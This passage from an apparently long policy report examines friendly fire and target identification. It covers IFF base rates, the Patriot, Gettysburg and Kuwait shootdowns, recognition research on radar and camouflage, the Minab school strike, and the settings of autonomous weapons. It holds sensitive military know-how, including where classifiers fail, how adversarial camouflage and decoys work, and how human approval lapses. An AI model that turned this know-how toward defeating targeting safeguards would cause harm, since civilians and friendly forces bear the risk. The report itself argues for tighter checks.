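| Only 1% of friendly equipment fails | 2 | 5 | 29% |
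| The enemy has 50 aircraft up | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| The enemy has 1 aircraft up | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The interrogator itself fails | 200 | 5 | 98% |

An aircraft that doesn't identify itself is more likely to be an enemy when the sky is full of enemies than when one's own side controls it. Crews can easily assume the opposite, because few people worry about friendly fire in a war they are winning comfortably.

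A second source can help a great deal. If a position-sharing network identifies nine out of ten silent friends, an average of 0.4 remain unidentified alongside the 5 enemies, so friends make up only 7 per cent of those still unidentified. This assumes that the network and the transponders fail independently. If the same fault or jamming disables both, friends again make up 44 per cent or more of the unidentified, though the crew may believe it has made two separate checks.

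The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a more extreme version of the fourth row. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted 9 engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in a thousand had looked like a missile and given no reply, Patriot crews would have seen about 41 false missiles and 9 real ones.

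### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

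The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation signals during the mission. The procedures for returning without IFF only helped a crew that knew its IFF had failed.

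On the ground, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's interrogator. This may have mattered less than the board implies, because a transponder without power would not have replied in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw too little of the surrounding air traffic.

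The battery's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile may have mattered most. They covered the many types of missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Using one generic set of criteria is less work than writing a new set for each war, but it has the same effect as adding types to the example drone's target list. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

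On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident", in the words of US Central Command's summary, and the centre ordered two launches. All three judgements concerned the same contact and came from people using the same kind of system. The summary doesn't explain why anyone mistook the jet for a missile.

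The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". Any aircraft was indeed likely to be friendly, but a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles. The British inquiry later found that a broken transponder contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The newspaper had considered that explanation unlikely because there had been three incidents, including one in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

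US Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, and 2 of them hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the Army found this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. The same losses amount to about one in 20,500 sorties. A supplier could truthfully quote the rate per sortie, but someone deciding whether to trust the system when it recommends firing needs the rate per engagement.

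### Faults that people already knew about

The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, and that this was unsurprising because it had done the same in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. A likely reason is that nobody dies when IFF fails in an exercise. The repair also involves at least two budgets. One service may own the transponder and another the interrogator, so each can wait for the other to pay.

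Hawley describes a similar history for the Patriot's software. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers didn't fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and operator training never included warnings about it. The Patriot had seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its users settled into a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles was to blame, during which the crews' awareness of other air traffic had "atrophied".

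This culture had a purpose, because ballistic missiles arrive within minutes and a crew that stops to debate each one may lose the people it protects. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design, and judged that Patriots had hit eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth. But it objected that the same settings did not suit a war with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, better data sharing and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

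US forces also quickly barred crews from fully automatic operation and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable, according to the newsletter Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. An enemy can fake an unencrypted reply much more easily, but the Iraqi air force wasn't flying, so reliability mattered more than secrecy. Using unencrypted IFF would be dangerous against an enemy with an air force.

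### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

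The Gettysburg had two ways to recognise the jets, and both were unreliable. Its IFF sometimes displayed stale replies, left out Mode 5 replies or failed to match IFF with data from other sensors. Link 16 had been degrading for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

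The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were accurately labelled "unknown", but the crew treated the label as a reason to suspect an attack. A known IFF fault should make a crew more cautious about treating silent contacts as hostile, because it moves the ship towards the last row of the table above.

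A pilot called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

Navy investigators mostly blamed the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group whose aircraft it was supposed to protect.

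U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention IFF. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. For comparison, Breaking Defense values another F/A-18 that the Truman lost at $60 million. Anyone who read only the press release would conclude that the sailors were at fault and have no reason to ask the supplier about its software.

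### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es that were taking part in the war against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms the losses and says all six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Reuters' *Kuwait mistakenly shoots down three US fighter planes* (2026) reports that the shootdown happened on the third day of Iranian strikes on Gulf states and that Kuwait had intercepted drones earlier that day.

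Who fired and why is less clear. CENTCOM attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which many readers would take to mean ground-based missile batteries. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles after mistaking the jets for enemy aircraft, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). The sources said Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, had declared the F-15s hostile when the jets appeared on radar. CENTCOM declined to comment.

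Neither account establishes whether the American transponders were working, whether the Kuwaitis had the right keys or whether anyone sent an IFF query. The case shows that allies could still shoot each other down in 2026, but it shouldn't count as evidence of an IFF failure.

The day before, a jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone had evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US soldiers, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Commanders who have just seen a drone get through will want their crews to fire sooner. But the investigators mainly found that the drone evaded the defences, not that anyone held fire to check its identity, so the deaths are not a reason to skip that check.

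### Separating the causes

An inquiry that blames "human error" or "a technical fault" doesn't help a buyer much, because each kind of cause needs a different remedy. The table leaves out the Kuwait case, whose cause is unknown.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | IFF fault with no cockpit warning | Not explained in Central Command's summary | Intermittent IFF faults, degraded Link 16 |
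| Settings | Missing Mode 1 codes, overly broad missile criteria | Not explained in Central Command's summary | Reduced radar coverage |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | Years of concentration on ballistic missiles | 7 of 45 days with the strike group |
| Time pressure | About one minute to decide | Belief that a missile was about to hit | Houthi attack under way |

Money and engineering can fix most equipment faults. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail, and a test of each aircraft's IFF response after take-off. The test is the better safeguard because it checks the whole exchange of question and reply, not just one piece of equipment. Someone also needs to be responsible for confirming the codes and criteria before each operation, and crews need practice with friendly forces that don't reply.

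Time pressure is harder to remove, and it makes all the other faults worse. A crew with ten minutes can telephone the airbase, but with one minute it has to act on what the screen shows. An autonomous weapon decides faster still. If its software treats a missing reply as further evidence of an enemy, as the Patriot's did, it will do so every time, even when its interrogator is broken. A safer rule would let a valid reply prevent an attack but would not count a missing reply as a reason to attack. The weapon would then need other evidence of hostility, and it should not attack autonomously if its IFF fails a self-test. This rule will let some real enemies through, which may be too dangerous for a ship under missile attack.

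### Why cheap drones often lack IFF

Small attack drones often fly without IFF. A transponder needs a transmitter, an antenna, an encryption unit and power, so a drone with a 2 kg warhead has to give up range or explosive to carry one. Miniature Mode 5 transponders exist, but they are better suited to larger, reusable drones.

Putting transponders on drones also creates security risks. A transponder's reply is a radio signal that can reveal the drone's position to an enemy with a receiver, although Mode 5 reduces this risk by replying only to queries it can authenticate. One-way drones also end their flights on the enemy's side, sometimes without exploding and with their electronics intact. An enemy who extracted a working key could pose as a friend until the key expired. Equipment that erases its keys reduces the risk, but an army that loses thousands of drones gives the enemy many chances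 to recover a key. Thousands of extra transponders would also crowd frequencies shared with civilian air traffic control.

Suppliers will almost certainly leave out transponders because of their price, unless the buyer insists on them. Even at $1,500, which is probably far too low for a certified military set, a transponder would take up a third of the $4,500 that the Drone Dominance Program pays for a long-range drone, and half of the $3,000 that the Pentagon is aiming for. The price per drone is fixed, so the supplier would have to absorb the cost and would gain nothing under the main scoring criteria.

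A cheap drone that doesn't identify itself to friendly troops puts more than itself at risk. If they shoot it down, the loss is small, because it carries nobody and its unit can launch another for $4,500. But when friendly drones are silent, silence becomes a less reliable sign that a drone is hostile, which affects everyone who has to defend against enemy drones.

Suppose the earlier count had 200 friendly drones in place of the aircraft, with 5 enemy drones among them. If none of the friendly drones has IFF, all 205 are silent and 98 per cent of them are friends, the same result as with a broken interrogator. Even if 180 of the friendly drones have transponders, with a 2 per cent failure rate, about 24 friends are still silent, and they make up 83 per cent of the silent drones. The defenders can waste ammunition on their own side or learn to ignore silent drones, in which case they will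 also ignore the next Shahed. A buyer who saves money by leaving out IFF therefore shifts the risk to the soldiers under the drone's flight path.

A full transponder has cheaper substitutes. A unit can tell its neighbours each flight's route and time, or the drone's controller can post its position on a shared map. A simple beacon with keys that last for only one flight would limit the damage from capture. But the shared map depends on the drone's radio link, and the Drone Dominance Program encourages drones that keep operating after the link fails. The map then shows only the drone's last reported position. A planned route still helps if the drone follows it, but a drone searching for a new target will leave that route.

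Pressure on the defenders is also growing. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum stresses the risk of delay, so troops could become quicker to shoot at drones just as more friendly ones are in the air. The Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems is well placed to test drones and counter-drone weapons together because it buys both. It could fly 50 friendly drones and 5 imitation enemy ones past a defending unit, with some transponders switched off and some radio links jammed, and count how many of each the unit shoots down.

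## Recognising enemies and civilians by sensor

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can identify friendly contacts but not civilians, who carry no military transponders. An army could not give civilians these transponders without letting its secret keys reach the enemy. Airliners transmit a civilian code, but cars, lorries and people on foot transmit nothing that identifies them as civilian, so a weapon has to infer what they are from their appearance, movement, the signals they emit or existing records.

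All of this evidence can mislead. Soldiers and civilians both drive ordinary pickups. A car speeding towards a checkpoint may hold an attacker or a family running from shellfire, and a phone that a fighter carried last week may be with his sister today. Records go out of date, and in February 2026 an outdated one reportedly led the US to fire missiles at a primary school in Iran.

### From training pictures to a marked target

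Target recognition software uses sensor data to assign an object to a class, such as tank or truck. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the work into detection, which finds the places in a large image where a target might be, and classification, which determines the class of the object in each place.

Engineers start with pictures that people have labelled by vehicle type. During training, a neural network assigns each picture to a class, and a program compares the result with the label and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the results mostly match the labels. The network can then give a new picture a score for each class, and in most designs the scores add up to 1. In the example drone, a vehicle might score 0.93 for tank, 0.05 for armoured carrier and 0.02 for tractor. Tanks are on the target list and 0.93 is above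 the confidence threshold of 0.90, so the software marks the vehicle for the operator.

A classifier's score of 0.93 for "tank" doesn't mean there is a 93 per cent chance that the vehicle is a tank. To find the real chance, testers would have to collect perhaps 200 vehicles that scored around 0.93 and count the tanks, and the result would apply only to similar terrain and traffic.

When the scores must add up to 1, the software also has no way to indicate "none of these". If the training pictures included no combine harvesters, it will still divide a harvester's score among the tank, the carrier and the tractor. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar objects, but expecting a single threshold to separate these perfectly from familiar ones is often unrealistic, according to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025).

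### A correct label and an unlawful attack

Recognising a tank doesn't settle whether the law allows an attack on it. The law of armed conflict protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The label in every row of this table is correct, but it isn't enough to determine whether an attack would be lawful.

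| In the picture | Label | Lawful to attack if | Unlawful to attack if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with its crew standing beside it | Tank | They have stopped to refuel | They are surrendering |
| Man lying next to a rifle | Armed person | He is taking aim | He is too badly wounded to fight |
| Lorry on a road to the front | Lorry | It carries shells | It carries grain |

Engineers could train a model to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but a hand a kilometre away is only a few pixels, and pictures of real surrenders are scarce. An enemy who learned which signals the model recognises could also fake them. Faking surrender is a war crime, but it is effective, and after the first ambush commanders would want the feature removed.

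A target list limited to tanks and missile launchers will seldom match civilian objects, provided the recognition works. Once a unit adds "pickup" or "armed person", most of the decision depends on things the software doesn't assess. The unit may have a sound reason for the addition, because an enemy short of military lorries will carry ammunition in civilian ones. A reviewer should still treat it as a bigger change than a slightly lower threshold. The reviewer should also ask what a supplier means by "identifies targets", since the tests behind that claim usually measure only whether the software named the object correctly.

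### 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them enemy

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through an area and 20 of them belong to the enemy. At one confidence threshold, the software detects 95 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other 980 as targets. A stricter threshold reduces the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
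|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles marked | 19 | 16 |
| Enemy vehicles missed | 1 | 4 |
| Other vehicles marked | about 20 | about 2 |
| Enemy share of marked vehicles | 49% | 89% |

Even with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, half of the marked vehicles are wrongly marked, because so few of the vehicles are enemy ones. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The looser setting sorts 97.9 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but software that never marked anything would score 98 per cent.

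The stricter setting misses three enemy vehicles that a lower threshold would catch, and the pressure to lower the threshold comes from those three. If they are tanks, they will fire on a unit, which will report the attack, and the log will show that the drone detected them but scored them just below the threshold. A lower threshold would also have wrongly marked about 18 more vehicles as enemy, roughly six for each extra tank. The people in those 18 vehicles have no way to complain to the programme office, so a manager who listens carefully to every complaint will keep hearing that the threshold is too high.

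A better recognition system could find the three tanks without making the 18 mistakes. Building one would require new pictures, training and tests, which might take months, whereas anyone with access can change the number in seconds.

Sometimes the looser setting is right. If the civilians have left and 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are enemy, the looser setting marks 475 of them and 10 other vehicles, while the stricter one marks 400 and 1. Few commanders would let 75 enemy vehicles go to avoid nine mistakes, although they might choose differently if the nine were buses full of people who left late. The decision depends on an estimate of who is still in the area, so whoever lowers the threshold should have to write that estimate down.

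### New ground and unfamiliar angles

The rates in that example were fixed, but real ones change with the surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. The standard test since the late 1990s has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A modern network correctly identified the vehicle in 99.1 per cent of the images. Shaya then blacked out a square covering the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still got 73.3 per cent right, while random guessing would get 10 per cent. Much of the score can therefore come from the ground each vehicle stood on.

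A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained the network on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes, where it reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on pictures held back from training. Its accuracy on factory, urban and woodland scenes was 22.8 per cent. When Shaya blacked out the background, accuracy on these scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the network's errors. SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored lower on these scenes, at 16.8 per cent.

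Accuracy also depends on the radar's downward viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

In the experiment most relevant to a weapon, Shaya trained the network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, and of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It named those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time, worse than the 22.4 per cent it managed when it had no pictures of any type at the test angle. It assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten to one of the 30 types it had seen at the test angle. It recognised the 30 types fairly well, at 69 per cent, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that it was failing on the other ten.

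A military picture library probably has gaps of this kind, because intelligence services work hard to photograph enemy armour from every side, while no one has a budget for photographing local farm machinery. If the effect carries over from civilian models to a mixed library, civilian vehicles are the most likely to get a wrong and confident label.

Shaya worked alone and the paper is a preprint, but its main result is in line with the dataset's own published baselines, which range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent for the same change of scene.

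### Camouflage, fog and decoys

Camouflage similarly makes detectors that use ordinary cameras less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 pictures of seven of those types with camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines naming the vehicle correctly with outlining it accurately, fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

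Pictures of camouflaged vehicles are hard to collect, so the team used Qwen, an AI image editor, to add camouflage to the training pictures. As a cruder alternative, they covered parts of the pictures with black bars.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plus black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
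| Plus AI-edited camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

The edited pictures helped a great deal with branches and nets, but not with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the editor couldn't depict convincingly. The average score for that camouflage fell slightly, by little more than it varied between training runs. After the team trained the editor on 14 pairs of pictures with real examples, the score rose to 76.5. A supplier that says it has trained its model "for camouflage" should therefore say which kinds, and test each on real pictures.

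The camouflaged vehicles were clearly visible in most of the test pictures. The detector had difficulty telling similar types apart, and the seven types included the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. The overall score gives the same weight to mistaking an M1A2 for a Leopard 2, which would do no harm in a NATO army, and mistaking it for a T-90, which could kill its crew.

Other groups make up for scarce pictures by generating whole scenes. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes generating pictures from prompts that specify deserts, snow, dust storms, thermal imaging and blurred drone footage. Stein and colleagues report that this approach improved detection with as few as eight real pictures per vehicle type.

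Weather has a smaller effect in the available figures. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, scored 92 at noon, 94 in rain and 79 in fog when detecting an ordinary vehicle. That research mainly studies paint patterns computed to mislead detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that such patterns still worked after its researchers pasted the vehicles into new places with different weather and seasons. That test used edited photographs, so it doesn't prove that a painted lorry would fool a drone.

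Neither Shaya nor Stein and colleagues tested decoys. A good decoy is a harder problem than camouflage because a stricter confidence threshold doesn't help. An inflatable tank with the right outline should score high because it looks like a tank. An enemy can also put one beside a house. Heat, radar and movement may expose the decoy, but detecting them requires more sensors, which raise the price of a drone that the buyer wants for $3,000.

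### How far laboratory results carry over

The percentages don't apply to a weapon, and some are probably too pessimistic. A weapon doesn't need to tell 40 civilian models apart, but in Shaya's 22.8 per cent, mistaking one van for another counts as an error. Stein and colleagues had only 24 training pictures per type, while a manufacturer may have thousands. A drone can also circle and look again from another side.

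The tests are too easy in other ways. Each radar image contains a single vehicle near the middle, most of the camouflage pictures are close-ups taken at ground level, and no enemy was adapting to the software. MSTAR covers military vehicles and ATRNet-STAR civilian ones, so neither measures how often a network mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, the error a reviewer most needs to know about.

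The general pattern is better supported than the percentages. For both radar and cameras, high scores in familiar conditions did not predict performance in new ones, and Shaya's networks labelled unfamiliar vehicles as familiar ones. The few figures from the field also show steep drops. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the software has changed since. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

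Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. A system can compare the angle at which it took a picture with the nearest angle in its library for each vehicle type, and refer the picture to an analyst if the gap is large. The example drone could do the same with its height and camera angle. But it would then refer pictures to an analyst more often, and it would have to break off the attack when enemy jamming blocked the link. A supplier competing on speed and on working without a link has no reason to offer this safeguard.

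A buyer can also ask for Shaya's two controls, one test with the vehicle blacked out and one with only the vehicle visible. These require two extra training runs. If the software still identifies tanks when they are blacked out, it is relying on something other than the vehicle itself, which a headline score would not show.

### The school in Minab

To identify buildings, militaries often rely on records instead of sensors, and the sensor only confirms that the missile has reached the right place. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts go up to nearly 200. People choose the locations that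 Tomahawks fly to, so the missiles did not pick their own target.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 a wall separated it from the base. A satellite picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The Los Angeles Times' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reported that the school also had a public website.

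A US intelligence analyst recorded the changes to the building in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official database from which planners draw targets. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data from which US Central Command took its target coordinates.

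According to NDTV, the New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery from 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. The date may be approximate, or somebody may have looked only for the building.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so what outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in it. They described an accumulation of small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff never reviewed the site. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon had cut those staff, scrapped a records database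 and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike on a school in Iran was a war crime. The United States rejects that finding, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, and has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report on the strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both houses of Congress would require its release. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

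### Whether AI played a part

Early reports on the Iran school strike mostly cleared AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. But in September, officials who knew the investigation's findings listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

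These accounts can both be true. The March sources were explaining how the school came to be on a target list, and every account traces that to people who didn't update a record. The September sources were also explaining why nobody caught the mistake. Outlook India reports that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven, which Palantir supplies, and apparently expected it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

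Maven also generated and ranked targets in the campaign, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The article stresses that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. The commander of Central Command has said that people made the final decisions. On the public evidence, AI didn't cause the original error but probably made it less likely to be caught, by speeding up the work and giving staff the false impression that the records had been checked. The unpublished report could show that AI played a larger or smaller part.

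Even if the software works perfectly, errors in target records cause more mistaken strikes when forces strike faster. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, that would mean about 13 mistaken strikes. Nobody has published the real error rate.

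Checking would not have taken long. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a record with recent imagery, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over three working days. But people had looked at the Minab site several times without effect, so a check helps only if its result reaches the target list. A safety constraint could enforce this by having the software block any fixed target unless a named person had confirmed its current use from imagery less than, say, 60 days old. This would remove some valid targets from the list on the eve of a war, and planners would object to that, but it would also have removed the school.

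### Sensors and frightened soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines may identify targets better than soldiers do. Soldiers get tired and angry, and a soldier who thinks a stranger is about to shoot may fire first. A drone run by software doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait for a better view. It can also detect heat in the dark and record what happens for an inquiry.

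People make terrible mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians, including seven children. US forces had misidentified the victims of the second strike. These cases show that human judgement is a low standard. They are weaker evidence that fear causes such mistakes, because the 2021 strike came from a drone whose crew were in no danger. The crew and their commanders misread what they saw, and software given the same intelligence might have misread it too.

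In the Pentagon data that Livingstone cites, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Maven. However, frightened soldiers may be less accurate than analysts at desks, and current software may be much more accurate than Maven was then. The 2003 Patriot shootings can support the case for either people or software, since the crews were under great pressure but the software had given them the wrong classification.

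A remotely controlled drone already offers much of this advantage, because its operator isn't in the line of fire and can accept losing the drone, and so can also wait before striking. Full autonomy adds little here unless the link to the operator fails. The willingness to wait disappears if the buyer rewards the shortest time from launch to strike.

Software errors also repeat across drones that carry the same model. If one soldier mistakes a tractor for a tank, another nearby may still identify it correctly, but 1,000 drones with the same model will all tend to misidentify that kind of tractor until someone notices and changes the model. A reviewer can look for this by sorting reported errors by vehicle type and place, because a cluster suggests a fault in the model.

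A fair trial would test soldiers and software on the same scenes, including civilians, wounded fighters and people surrendering. The soldiers would be tired and under simulated fire, and the terrain would be absent from the software's training data. Testers would count mistaken attacks and missed enemies for both. They would also test a third group, soldiers who could accept or reject the software's suggestions, to find out whether soldiers and software do better together.

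## Setting the conditions for attack and the human check

A soldier who can reject the software's suggestions is a safeguard only if the weapon waits for the soldier's answer. Whether it waits is one of five settings that a commander controls, usually through a planner who enters them before launch. The other four are the target list, the area, the confidence threshold and how long the weapon may search. All five take minutes to change, and the people who change them are often under fire or report to someone who is under fire.

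| Setting | Why a unit loosens it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | The enemy moves shells in ordinary lorries | The drone attacks a lorry full of food |
| Area | Targets drive off before the drone arrives | The larger area takes in a village |
| Duration | Nothing turned up in the first ten minutes | The traffic changes after the planner last looked |
| Confidence threshold | The drone flew past a real tank | More false identifications |
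| Approval | Jamming cuts the link, or targets arrive faster than the operator can check them | Nobody looks at the target before the attack |

Some weapons are constrained almost entirely by the area in which they may attack. Operators of Brimstone, a British missile, assign it a target grid, and it finds tanks or other vehicles there on its own, as Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute explains in *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. The grid may be a better limit than an operator watching blurred video if it contains only an armoured column, but if a market road runs through it, the safety of civilians on the road depends on how well the missile tells one vehicle from another.

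Duration gets less attention but can matter as much. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area and the software wrongly identifies 2 per cent of them as targets. If the errors are independent, a drone that searches for ten minutes encounters 10 vehicles and has an 18 per cent chance of misidentifying at least one. In two hours it encounters 120, and the chance rises to 91 per cent with the same threshold. Long flights also leave more time for faults. An expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

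The approval step comes under the most pressure because it needs a working radio link and a person with time to spare. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact. Russian jamming is one cause, and a steep dive can also break the drone's satellite connection, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край*, a Bulgarian summary of the interview. The link therefore tends to fail close to the target, where the picture is clearest, so an operator who waits for a good view may lose the chance to approve the attack.

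Having fewer soldiers than Russia adds to the pressure on Ukraine. It wants one person to run several drones, so that person would make fewer decisions about each one. Waiting for a second look also endangers the operator, because the enemy can target the operator's transmitter.

### How an approval step disappears

The example drone can go from needing a decision on each target to needing none, with the same camera, computer and warhead.

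| Approval setting | What the operator does | If the link fails before an answer | US class |
|---|---|---|---|
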